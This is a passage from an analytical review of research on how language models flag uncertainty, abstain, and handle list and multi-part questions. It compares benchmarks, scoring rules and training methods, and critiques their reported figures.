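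The preprint's part-by-part comparison of flags should have been the most direct evidence on transfer, but it has a larger problem. In it, the short-trained Llama expressed uncertainty about 43.5% of all parts in long answers. The main table allows at most 21%, even if we count every known part that the model failed to state correctly as a flag. The caption and the text also define one category in opposite ways (uncertain when asked alone but certain in the long answer, or the reverse). It seems best to disregard the comparison.

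Yang and colleagues published the paper in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The published abstract repeats that current models fail to convey uncertainty properly in long answers and that training helps more than prompting, but it contains no scores. The numbers in both tables come from the preprint or are calculated from its figures.

The known-or-unknown labels are also rather lenient. A part that a model gets right 20% of the time has a 67% chance of counting as known, because one correct answer in five tries is enough. Cheng and colleagues' rule requires ten correct answers out of ten, so it would almost always turn the same part into a training example for refusal. If Yang and colleagues kept that rule for the short-answer runs, they trained the models to flag many parts that UNCLE then counts as known, and the table overstates the harm done by the training.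 The share of parts labeled known is the same in all the Llama runs, to within rounding, so Yang and colleagues presumably measured it once, before training.

GPT-4o both detects the flags and grades the other answers. Yang and colleagues checked this against human judgement, but *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* warns that evaluations of this kind are highly sensitive to imperfect labels. Its benchmark avoids such labels by using six generated tasks that each have exactly one correct long answer. Grading noise could easily explain the difference between 50.7% and 51.1%, but much less easily the gap between 38.6% and 13.4%.

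### The same fact in a short and a long answer

UNCLE uses short questions to determine what a model knows, which is a fair basis for judging long answers only if the model can produce the same facts in them. Before training, Llama's known-to-correct rate was 89.2% on short questions and 81.6% in long answers, so it lost some facts in the long answers. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, studied this loss directly, without abstention.

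The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half from the most viewed and half from the least viewed of the past five years. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini-high wrote five factual questions and one long question that asks for all five facts. The researchers checked every question by hand, then gave both the short and long questions to 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer matched the reference.

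For almost every model, the two forms agreed on 73% to 78% of the facts. Agreement means that both answers were right or both were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. If a model were right on 45% of short questions and 40% of long ones, and the results were independent, the two forms would agree 51% of the time. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report a signed score, the share of facts right in both forms minus the share wrong in both. It ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, so more of the agreement came from wrong answers than from right ones. At 75% agreement, the best score means that about 37% of facts were right in both forms and 38% were wrong in both, and the worst means 12% and 63%.

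When the short and long answers disagreed, the short answer was usually right and the long one wrong. Some of these disagreements must be grading errors. The judge matched a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If all its mismatches were independent mistakes, grading alone would make about 12% of consistent pairs look inconsistent. Roughly 17% of the facts would still show a real difference.

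Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily with a fact's position in the request, from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the growing load of answering several things. Another possibility is that o3-mini-high tended to put the better-known facts first. Accuracy on the short questions, sorted by the same positions, would show which explanation is right, because each short question asks for only one thing.

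They also found what they call momentum. After four right answers in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, and after three wrong ones it was right only 24% of the time. They read this as confirmation that errors snowball within a response. But the dataset deliberately mixes famous and obscure topics, and this alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a model gets each fact right with probability 0.6 on half of the topics and 0.2 on the other half, and no answer has any influence on the next. After four right answers the topic is almost certainly one of the easier half, so the chance of a fifth is

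(0.6⁵ + 0.2⁵) / (0.6⁴ + 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.60,

and the same reasoning gives 0.24 after three wrong ones. Both are close to the reported figures. This doesn't rule out snowballing, but to demonstrate it researchers would have to change an early answer and see whether the later ones change too.

In the last part of the study, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues switched off model components one at a time to find which ones each answer depended on. When the answers about a fact agreed across the two forms, they relied on more similar sets of components. Using six measures of this similarity, the researchers could predict with 78% accuracy whether the answers would agree. Always predicting agreement would be nearly as accurate, if the test cases agreed as often as the rest. The ROC-AUC of 0.85 is more impressive, because it means that a randomly chosen fact with agreeing answers got a higher score than a randomly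 chosen fact with disagreeing answers 85% of the time.

A part that UNCLE treats as "known" may not be available to the model in a long answer. If the model gets the chemist's university right when asked for it alone but would get it wrong in the biography, it makes sense to flag it there, but UNCLE counts that flag as a mistake.

### Why the training might not transfer

The loss of facts in long answers cannot by itself explain the missing flags, because a model that recalls less of what it learned should, if anything, flag more. Errors may instead increase while the model's assessment of its own knowledge stays the same. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) found a similar pattern: the number of unsupported claims could rise without a significant change in models' assessments of their own knowledge. The paper attributes this to long-form generation itself.

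Perhaps the models still distinguish known from unknown facts, and only the cut-off for abstaining is wrong for the new task. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports this pattern in an experiment that trained a small add-on to a 7-billion-parameter model and left the model's own parameters unchanged. The add-on learned when to abstain on αNLI, a set of short reasoning problems about everyday events, and was then tested on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage. Its abstention score still ranked items without enough information above answerable ones about 93% of the time. Performance suffered because the answers were worse and because training had fixed the cut-off. However, both tasks are short, and the unanswerable items lack information in the prompt, which is different from the model not knowing a fact.

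UNCLE's numbers don't fit this explanation very well. If the short-trained Llama separated known from unknown parts as well in long answers as it does on short questions, and only flagged less often, then flagging 13% of unknown parts would mean flagging about 4% of known ones. The estimate for known parts is 9%, so the flags in long answers are less well placed as well as fewer. The model's internal states may still contain the distinction even if the text doesn't reflect it, but we can't tell from the answers alone.

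The form of the training examples is a more likely cause. Cheng and colleagues' stock refusals are always the whole response, so a model trained on them sees no examples of leaving out the supervisor in the middle of a paragraph about the chemist. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) offers indirect support. Its models learned countries' capitals from plain statements and then had to supply them in other forms, such as a list. At an exposure of 5%, examples of the requested form raised accuracy to 0.381, compared with 0.003 for paraphrased statements. The examples helped even when they concerned different facts or had wrong answers, so the models were learning the form separately from the facts. If flagging works the same way, a model needs some long examples, though not necessarily about the facts it will have to flag. The good results of the mixed runs are consistent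 with this, but 70% of the examples in those runs were long, so they give little evidence of how few would be enough.

Yang and colleagues suggest that long examples, with uncertainty about several parts at once, prepare a model for the easier case of a single question. This restates the result more than it explains it. Their experiment shows that long-form training as a whole matters, but it can't separate their explanation from the alternatives, because the short and long runs differ in several ways at once. They differ in the form of the examples, the method used to produce them, and probably the amount of practice, since one biography can contain half a dozen decisions about what to flag and a trivia question contains one.

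Researchers could separate these explanations with a fairly cheap experiment. They could cut the long training examples into single questions and answers, keeping the same facts and flags, and train one model on the pieces and another on the intact texts. If both models flagged equally well in long answers, the amount and content of the training would be responsible. If the model trained on the pieces did worse, the cause would have to be the form of the training examples.

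## List questions

UNCLE's long questions name every part that the answer should cover, so a reader can see when the supervisor or spouse is missing. List questions don't specify their parts, so a reader who asks "Which countries border Germany?" and gets seven names can't tell from the question that two of the nine countries are missing.

Lists also complicate the test for what a model knows. Researchers can ask for the chemist's birthplace alone, but they can't ask for Denmark without naming it. "Does Germany border Denmark?" tests whether a model can confirm an item, and a model may pass that test without ever producing the item in a list. A model's knowledge of a list can therefore fall short in three ways:

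- *Missing items* belong on the list, but the model can't recall them.
- *Doubtful items* come up as candidates, but the model can't reliably tell whether they belong.
- *Unknown completeness* means that the model can't tell whether anything is left to add.

A model can flag or drop a doubtful item in a list, just as it can a doubtful employer in a biography. It cannot flag an item it has missed, so it can warn the reader only with a remark about the whole list, such as "there may be others". Naming the items is also partly separate from establishing that the list is complete. A model that can name only seven of Germany's neighbours may still be able to state that there are nine, and so report that two are missing. Another model may name all nine without being able to confirm that none are missing.

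### Scoring a list

Suppose a model names Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Switzerland and Hungary. Hungary is wrong, and Denmark and Luxembourg are missing. Seven of the eight names are right, so correctness is 7/8 = 0.875. The full list has nine names, so completeness is 7/9 = 0.78. Many benchmarks combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.82 here. An all-or-nothing grader marks the answer wrong. The last column below applies the per-part rule with a penalty of L = 3 to the names alone.

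| Answer | Correctness | Completeness | F1 | All-or-nothing | Per-part score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine neighbours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| The eight names above | 0.875 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0 | 4 |
| The seven right names | 1 | 0.78 | 0.875 | 0 | 7 |
| The seven right names and "there may be others" | 1 | 0.78 | 0.875 | 0 | 7 |
| Refusal | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping Hungary raises correctness, F1 and the per-part score, but doesn't change completeness or the all-or-nothing score. Adding the warning raises none of the scores, although the warning is true and useful.

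Training that treats each question as either answerable or not handles this question badly. Gekhman and colleagues avoided the problem by removing questions with several correct answers. If R-Tuning compared the eight names with the full list, it would put the question in its uncertain set. The training target would then be either all nine countries followed by "I am unsure", which casts as much doubt on France as on Luxembourg, or a refusal, which leaves out seven countries that the model can name.

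Cheng and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule would be even stricter. If a model recalls each neighbour 99% of the time, independently, and never adds a wrong one, its chance of producing all 90 names across ten answers without an omission is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. The other 60% of the time, the question would become a training example for refusal.

### Datasets with many answers per question

*QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of questions with at least five answers each, such as "Who was drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?", built from Wikidata and Wikipedia tables. The 2,000 development and test questions have a mean of 13 answers and a median of seven. The benchmark measures correctness, completeness and F1, along with the share of questions for which a system finds at least 80% of the answers. Most of the systems tested could search Wikipedia, and the best reached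 an F1 of 32.8%. Without documents, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 reached an F1 of 13.8% and found at least 80% of the answers to only 1.9% of the questions. That model is now very old, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

*QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,357 queries that combine conditions with an implied "and", "or" or "not", such as "shorebirds that are not sandpipers". Each has up to 20 answers. QUEST is purely a search task, in which systems pick out matching Wikipedia pages. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) tests systems on QUEST and on an extension with 11,854 queries.

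In QUEST, the best search component placed an average of 47.6% of the right pages among its first 100 candidates, but it placed all of them there for only 14.2% of queries. Many of the wrong pages that the final filter accepted were near misses. In a hand-checked sample from queries that joined two conditions with "and", 83% of these pages failed just one condition, as an Italian crime film set in the wrong decade would.

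Both datasets have incomplete reference lists. One of QAMPARI's authors spent up to 12 minutes searching for further answers to each of 200 test questions and found some for 70% of them, with an average of about three per question. Malaviya and colleagues rechecked pages that had been counted as errors for their best system and judged 28.8% of them correct. Systems therefore lose marks for some correct items. Amouyal and colleagues found that the extra answers did not change the ranking of systems, so the gaps matter less for comparing systems than for judging a single list.

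Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) built *MAQA* to test whether measures of confidence still work when a question has several right answers. They wanted questions with clear, finite sets of answers. The dataset has 2,042 questions: 642 on world knowledge, 400 in mathematics and 1,000 that ask which of several statements are true. Of the world-knowledge questions, 592 have 4.5 answers on average, and the other 50 have much longer lists, such as the members of the Commonwealth.

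### Confidence when several answers are right

Many of these measures assume one right answer. A model listing Germany's neighbours can correctly start with any of nine countries. If it divided its probability evenly among them, each would get 11%, which would look like guessing on a question with one answer. After it has listed eight, only one correct name is left, which would get 100%, although the model knows no more than it did at the start. R-Tuning's entropy variant has the same weakness. Ten requests for "a country that borders Germany" could produce nine different correct answers, which it would count as uncertainty.

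Yang, Yoo and Lee compared several measures on questions with one answer and questions with many. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones on world knowledge, in per cent. A score of 50 is no better than chance.

| Measure of confidence | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest next-word probability | 68.6 | 62.7 |
| Entropy of next-word probabilities | 74.9 | 68.2 |
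| Confidence stated by the model | 65.2 | 61.9 |
| Agreement among five responses | 81.0 | 78.8 |

The first two rows average six open models and the last two average a partly different group of five, so comparisons across a row are more reliable than comparisons down a column. Even so, agreement fell least, and most of its decline comes from one model, Qwen1.5-7b, which fell from 81.6 to 62.1. The average for the other four rose slightly, from 80.8 to 83.0.

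The probability of the top answer fell as the number of right answers grew, but the combined probability of the top five stayed about the same. Yang, Yoo and Lee infer that models rank some right answers well ahead of others, which would explain why entropy remains useful. On the mathematics and true-or-false tasks, by contrast, the highest probability exceeded 0.9 in some models and rose further after the first answer. Stated confidence was mostly above 80 out of 100 whether a question had one answer or several.

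Agreement here is measured over the whole response, so it doesn't identify the doubtful item. Counting how often each country appears would. If France appears in all ten samples and Hungary in only two, Hungary is the one to drop. But sampling can't reveal a country that never appears. MAQA's main results also score lists by correctness, so they show how well confidence predicts wrong items but not missing ones.

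### Checking the items already listed

An early method for removing doubtful items was to have the model check its own list. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In the better versions, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, so it can't simply repeat its mistakes.

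In a test of the method with Llama 65B on 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. In an illustration with ChatGPT, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but the answer to "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is Chicago. The two percentages measure different tasks. Naming a person's birthplace is probably easier than naming people born in a given place, which is why the check is useful.

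The best version raised the share of listed names that were right from 0.17 to 0.36. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, and right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. Under the per-part rule, the checked list scores better whenever the penalty for a wrong name is more than about a tenth of the credit for a right one. With a penalty of L = 1, the average score improves from −2.36 to −0.30, which is still worse than giving no answer.

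Checks also work better as open questions than as yes-or-no questions. On a second set of list questions, taken from QUEST, open checks gave a correctness of 0.22 and yes-or-no checks gave 0.19. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed in a few ChatGPT examples that the model tends to confirm whatever claim a yes-or-no question contains, so "Does Germany border Hungary?" is a riskier check than "Which countries border Hungary?"

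Checking a list in this way can't find missing items, because the questions cover only names already in the draft. The Boston questions each had about 600 recorded answers, and the experiment didn't score completeness. Ignoring completeness is reasonable when the request is for "some" politicians, but not when it is for all of Germany's neighbours.

### How a model produces a list and when it stops

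Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied what happens inside two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, as they list a country's cities, an artist's songs or an actor's films. They translated the output of individual components into scores for possible next words, and they disrupted parts of the input to see which ones mattered. They found roughly the following sequence for each new item:

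1. In the middle layers, *attention*, which moves information between positions in the text, carries information about the subject (such as the country) to the point where the next word will appear.
2. Other components, called *MLPs*, use this information to raise the scores of all the answers, including those already on the list.
3. In the last layers, attention lowers the scores of answers already given, and the MLPs strengthen the effect.

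Earlier answers block repetition and slightly raise the scores of new answers. Disrupting either the subject or the earlier answers changed the probability of the next answer by around 0.55.

No step in this sequence counts the remaining items. Once a model has named all the neighbours it can recall, suppression keeps their scores low, and Hungary may be the highest-scoring candidate left. Whether the model names Hungary then depends on whether its score is higher than the score for ending the list. The score for ending could reflect how well the model recalls the remaining items or how long such lists usually are. Dhuliawala and colleagues observed something like the latter in biographies, where output length essentially followed the examples in the prompt.

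Yan and Jia's experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because every prompt asked for exactly three items and the analysis kept only lists with three correct answers. Llama produced such a list for 72.6% of countries but only 12.6% of artists. If its chance of getting each song right was independent of the others, 12.6% would mean it got each one right about half the time, and the filter would also have discarded many partly correct lists. A direct test would be to ask a model for all of Germany's neighbours and record the probability that it stops after each name. If that probability rose only when the model had no more correct names to give, the result would be useful evidence of completeness.

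### Rival answers and lists

A set of answers can consist of *rival answers*, at most one of which is expected to be right, or it can be a list whose items can all be right. For example, a doctor who suspects appendicitis or a kidney stone is naming rival answers, while a doctor's order for a blood count and a urine test is a list. The example comes from *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), whose method, Multi-Answer RL, trains a model on both kinds of set.

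The model gives K different answers and a confidence for each. In the main experiments K is 3, and the prompt fixes it. The reward is

(number of right answers) − (1/K) × Σ(qᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term, called the Brier score, is smallest on average when each confidence equals the probability that its answer is right.

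The confidences for a set of rival answers can sum to at most 1, and the remainder is the probability that the right answer isn't in the set. For a list, the sum is the expected number of right items. If the model gives seven of Germany's neighbours 0.95 each and Hungary 0.35, the sum is 7.0. A reader who knows that Germany has nine neighbours can infer that about two are missing. A reader who doesn't know the total can't tell from the confidences whether any are missing, even if the confidences are perfect.

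Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses. The model's sets of three diagnoses contained 0.77 right ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. (The paper's formula for this measure divides by K, but some of its coding results exceed 1, so the figures must be counts.) However, its first answer was right 43% of the time instead of 55%. With the confidence term, the average gap between the model's confidence that a set contained a right answer and how often one did fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

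Training worked less well for rival answers. Puri and colleagues removed some of the source text from trivia questions with one right answer, and the trained model's three answers included the right one only 27% of the time. The format allowed the model to leave probability unassigned for other possible answers, and a well-calibrated model would have left about 73% on average. This model assigned far too much to its three answers, with a gap of 0.44. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to make the confidences add up to one, which training didn't overcome.

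### Training a model to say that there may be others

The format gives a model no way to say that a list may be incomplete. The reward also doesn't teach a model when to stop adding answers. If the model could choose K, another answer with probability p of being right would add p to the first term and, with honest confidences, increase the Brier penalty by at most p(1 − p)/(K + 1), which is smaller than p. Every addition, however unlikely to be right, would raise the expected reward, so the model should never stop. The per-part rule with a fixed penalty for each error does give a reason to stop, because adding an unlikely item lowers the expected reward. But it still gives no credit for saying that the list may be incomplete.

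QAMPARI's training examples teach a model to produce the whole reference list, whether or not it can recall every item. Chain-of-Verification removes doubtful names, and MAQA measures confidence in the answers given. None of the three trains a model to say that there may be other answers it doesn't know.

One way to score completeness is to treat "these are all of them" as an extra claim with its own probability, under the same rule as the items. With L = 3, the model should make the claim only if it is more than 75% likely to be true. Long lists make this standard hard to meet. A model that recalls each of nine neighbours 90% of the time, independently, produces all nine only 39% of the time, so it should usually say that others may exist.

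Such training would need lists that are known to be complete. MAQA's finite lists might work, but most of QAMPARI's wouldn't. If a model reproduced QAMPARI's reference lists exactly and warned that more answers might exist, the warning would be right for 70% of the rechecked questions, but a grader using the original lists would always mark it wrong.

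## Requests that name several parts or entities

A list question requires the model to find the items, but many requests name every part. Suppose someone asks for the birth years of Marie Curie, Dorothy Hodgkin and an obscure botanist, and the model knows only the first two. We can write the ideal reply in advance: 1867 for Curie, 1910 for Hodgkin, and "I don't know" for the botanist.

Instead of giving this reply, a model can invent a year for the botanist or refuse the whole request. It can also handle all three parts properly but add a false detail, such as that Hodgkin was born in London (she was born in Cairo). The table scores these replies with a penalty of L = 3 for each false claim, first on the three years alone and then on every claim.

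| Reply | Score on the three years | Score on every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two right years, "I don't know" for the botanist | 2 | 2 |
| Two right years and an invented one | −1 | −1 |
| Refusal of the whole request | 0 | 0 |
| Two right years, "I don't know", and a false birthplace | 2 | −1 |

A grader with a checklist of the named parts would miss the false birthplace. Readers may miss it too, because it accompanies a correct answer.

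### Why partly sufficient material counts as insufficient

Researchers can most easily control which facts are missing when the facts come from supplied documents, because they can leave a fact out. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system searches for documents relevant to a question and passes them to the model. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels the documents for each question as sufficient only if they contain all the information necessary for a definitive answer, and as insufficient otherwise. If a question asks for the birth years of Curie, Hodgkin and the botanist, documents that give only the first two are labeled insufficient, the same as documents that give none.

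The rule makes sense for the questions they studied, which have one answer each. In one example, the question is in which year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. Documents that name the publisher but not the year don't answer any of it. The same logic applies to MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions. Its unanswerable questions lack the paragraphs for some of the steps, according to *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention. A request for three birth years is different, because each year answers part of it.

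The main labeller, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. It is prompted to break the question into smaller ones, answer each, and then output a single 1 or 0. For the birth years, the smaller questions would presumably include one per person, so the labeller would identify which year is missing, but its label wouldn't show this. Joren and colleagues suggest a graded score as future work, but a score of two thirds wouldn't show which year is missing either.

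The researchers don't recommend refusing whenever the label is "insufficient", because models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, often from memory. Using the label in training also helped little. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, 400 of which had insufficient documents and "I don't know" as the target. The model then abstained on 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8% before fine-tuning. Because the training was unstable, this is weak evidence against such targets in general.

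Splitting a request into parts before labelling it removes most of the need for a graded score. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) divides a query into sub-queries and checks whether the answer and the documents cover each one. When its judge could use the label "partial" as well as "yes" and "no", it used "partial" for only 3.9% of the judgements about answers to close-ended questions and 6.6% for open-ended ones. Partial coverage was more common in the document passages, at 11.3% for close-ended questions and 17.1% for open-ended ones.

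### A pilot that scores each part

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot study from November 2026, Vahid Mohammadi gave models a short text and a question with three parts. He wrote five scenarios about UK immigration, international education and software tools, each with six versions of the text. Three versions cover a single part, one covers parts one and two, one covers parts one and three, and one covers all three. The resulting 30 cases have 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. Under Joren and colleagues' rule, only the five complete texts would count as sufficient, so a model that refused in every other case would withhold 35 of the 50 covered parts.

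Some of the incomplete texts suggest an answer they don't support. One scenario asks whether a visa applicant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. The version that omits the second answer states that applicants pay the surcharge and that dependants have the same entitlement as the main visa holder. It doesn't state whether paying the surcharge makes healthcare free, but a reader could easily infer that it does for the whole family.

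A judge model gives each part one of six verdicts:

- *Correct answer*: the text covers the part, and the model answers from the text alone.
- *Answer plus claim*: the text covers the part, and the model answers it but adds an unsupported claim.
- *Unnecessary withholding*: the text covers the part, but the model doesn't answer it.
- *Correct withholding*: the text doesn't cover the part, and the model makes no claim about it.
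- *Unsupported claim*: the text doesn't cover the part, but the model makes a claim anyway.
- *Refusal*: the model declines on safety or policy grounds.

Silence counts as correct withholding, just like "I don't know". A claim still counts after a hedge, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on income" is unsupported. A true claim is also unsupported if it is not in the text.

Mohammadi tested two small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open Llama 3.1 8B. He sampled five responses per case because answers at temperature zero had matched within a day but changed between days. In one condition, the prompt only introduced the text as reference material. The other condition added an instruction to answer only from that material and to say so if it didn't cover a part. The first three rows below exclude refused parts.

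| Share of parts, Haiku as judge | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, instruction | Llama, no instruction | Llama, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Covered parts withheld unnecessarily | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| All parts refused | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

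Without the instruction, both models filled most of the gaps. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the prompt didn't rule out using other knowledge and some of the claims may have been true. The instruction almost eliminated the unsupported claims. It also made Llama withhold 7% of the covered parts, but that was only about 15 more parts withheld, compared with about 150 fewer gaps filled.

Mohammadi found that the remaining errors mostly overstated the text. For example, one answer gave a flat "no" when the text said only that many job sites prohibit bots, and another turned a typical English test score of 6.5 into "the score needed". This fits Haiku better than Llama, since the rounded rates imply that Llama's remaining errors included roughly 20 additions, 17 unnecessary withholdings and 12 filled gaps.

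### How much depends on the judge

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more additions in the same responses.

| Run | Gaps filled: Haiku judge | Gaps filled: Sonnet judge | Additions: Haiku judge | Additions: Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no instruction | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Llama, no instruction | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Haiku, instruction | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
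| Llama, instruction | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The instruction greatly reduced gap-filling according to both judges. Without it, the share of parts handled properly was 10 percentage points higher for Haiku than for Llama when Haiku was the judge, but the difference disappeared when Sonnet was. The Haiku judge may have favoured its own answers, but it was also more lenient towards Llama's, and the data can't show whether self-preference or general leniency explains the difference.

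Mohammadi checked the judging by labelling three samples of 30 parts each without seeing the judge's verdicts. He and the Haiku judge agreed on 28 parts in the first round, before he added the verdict "answer plus claim". They agreed on 18 after he added it and on 20 in the last round, when Sonnet agreed with him on 22. Most disagreements in the last round were about whether a covered part had an unsupported addition. Overstatement, the main remaining error, is therefore also the one the pilot measures least reliably.

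RAGAS faithfulness, a standard automatic measure of how many of a response's statements the supplied text supports, is no substitute. In a check of 20 responses, it scored every one below full marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean. It counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so it penalises the correct reply when the text doesn't cover part of a request.

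The study has other limits. One person wrote the 30 cases and the scoring rules and supplied all the human labels. Both judges belong to the same model family, and one is also one of the two models tested. Haiku's results with the instruction are almost perfect, so the dataset probably can't distinguish between stronger models that get the same instruction.

### From supplied documents to memory

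The pilot tests whether a model stays within a supplied text, which may omit facts the model knows. It does not test whether the model recognises gaps in its own memory. If a user asks for the three birth years without supplying documents, the model should give every year it knows.

The effect of the instruction is the result least likely to carry over, because a model can compare each part of a question with a text in its prompt but has no similar record of what it knows. Yang and colleagues also told their models to express uncertainty, yet none of them flagged even 10% of the unknown parts. The comparison is loose because they used different models and a different measure, but the gap is very large.

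The scoring method carries over much better. Researchers can replace "covered" and "uncovered" with "known" and "unknown", as estimated by repeated sampling, and keep the verdicts almost unchanged. The main adjustment is that an added claim should count as an error only if it is false. A separate verdict for additions would still be useful, because a checklist of birth years would miss the false birthplace given for Hodgkin whether the model used a document or its memory.

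### Several people or questions in one prompt

Even fairly recent models are much less accurate about obscure subjects than famous ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's long answers had factuality scores of 0.74 to 0.88 for well-known entities and 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones. *CoLoTa* (2025) found that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 were less accurate on questions about obscure entities than on questions about well-known ones, but answered almost as many of them. *HalluLens* (2025) tests models on questions about invented animals, products and events, but each of its sample prompts names only one.

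We found no closed-book test that names a famous person and an obscure or invented one in the same prompt and scores an ordinary model on each. Each of UNCLE's long questions names several parts, all about the same subject.

The closest match comes from *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset of questions about fictional authors, which lets researchers control what a model has learned. It combined a question about an author the model was supposed to forget with one about an author it was supposed to remember. In the paper's example, a model that had never been trained on information about the first author made up an answer about his genre and correctly named the second author.

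The models that had undergone unlearning often treated both authors the same way. One model, which had learned through preference training to refuse questions about the forgotten authors, refused the whole prompt. Another used ECO, a method in which a classifier decides whether a prompt concerns forgotten information. In the example, the classifier classed the whole prompt as permitted, so the model named both authors. Across the test set, models using either method usually erred by refusing the whole prompt, although they gave usable answers when asked only about the remembered authors.

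A third method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely. Its scores on remembered authors barely changed when the questions came in pairs, though they were lower to begin with. We would expect this if the problem comes from making one decision for the whole prompt. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, extended the test to four datasets, including one about real celebrities. They also report that unlearned models gave much less information about the remembered subject when the prompt also asked about a forgotten one.

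These models had learned to withhold certain facts, which is different from lacking them. ECO's model could still name the author it was meant to forget. To test ordinary ignorance directly, researchers could choose people whose birth years a model always or never gets right when asked about each person alone. They could then ask about these people in groups of three and count how often a known year disappears or an invented one appears, compared with the separate questions.

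Other studies give models several questions at once without controlling which answers the models know. In *Compound-QA*, by Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), nine open models did notably worse on questions made of several related sub-questions than on single questions. *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2024) compares two ways of asking for the same classifications. Models were 32 percentage points more accurate when they labelled every item in a batch than when separate prompts asked them to pick out the items in each category. Part of that gap may reflect stricter scoring, since picking out items allows errors that are impossible when labelling each one.

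*MAC-Tuning* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training partial abstention on such prompts. It joins three questions at random and labels each one "sure" or "unsure" in the same way as R-Tuning. It then fine-tunes Llama 3 8B, first to give the right answers and then to add the labels. In the birth-year example, the model would still give a year for the botanist but mark it as unsure.

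The table shows results on two question sets that come without documents, ParaRel (single facts) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam). *Average precision* is higher when the model is more certain of its right answers than of its wrong ones. *Calibration error* is the average gap between certainty and accuracy, so lower is better. Both are percentages, and every test used three questions per prompt.

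| Training | ParaRel: average precision | ParaRel: calibration error | MMLU: average precision | MMLU: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 40.8 | 50.3 | 43.8 |
| Single questions | 73.5 | 10.7 | 58.3 | 25.7 |
| Sets of three | 76.1 | 3.6 | 63.1 | 12.5 |

Training on single questions produced most of the gain in average precision, which looks better than the transfer that Yang and colleagues found from short questions to long answers. The format may explain the difference, since numbering keeps the answers separate and a second prompt covers each one. But average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't only measure whether the model recognizes what it doesn't know. On ParaRel, training on sets of answers without any confidence marks reached only 53.7, which suggests that the marks produced most of the improvement.

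If a model knows half of the questions, 75% of random sets of three will mix known and unknown questions. But Huang and colleagues pool all the sets, so their results don't show whether one unknown question makes the model less sure of the two it knows.

### When the parts cannot be answered separately

Some requests name two people but ask for only one fact. If a user asks whether Marie Curie or the botanist was older, the model needs some information about both. Knowing that Curie was born in 1867 doesn't answer half of the question. The model can still give that year and say it doesn't know the botanist's, which leaves the user only one date to look up. The all-or-nothing rule is right for the comparison itself, as it is when one claim depends on another.

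The model may not need an exact value for the missing part. If it knows that the botanist was still at school in 1950, it can safely answer that Curie was older. A test that requires both birth years would wrongly mark this comparison as unknown.

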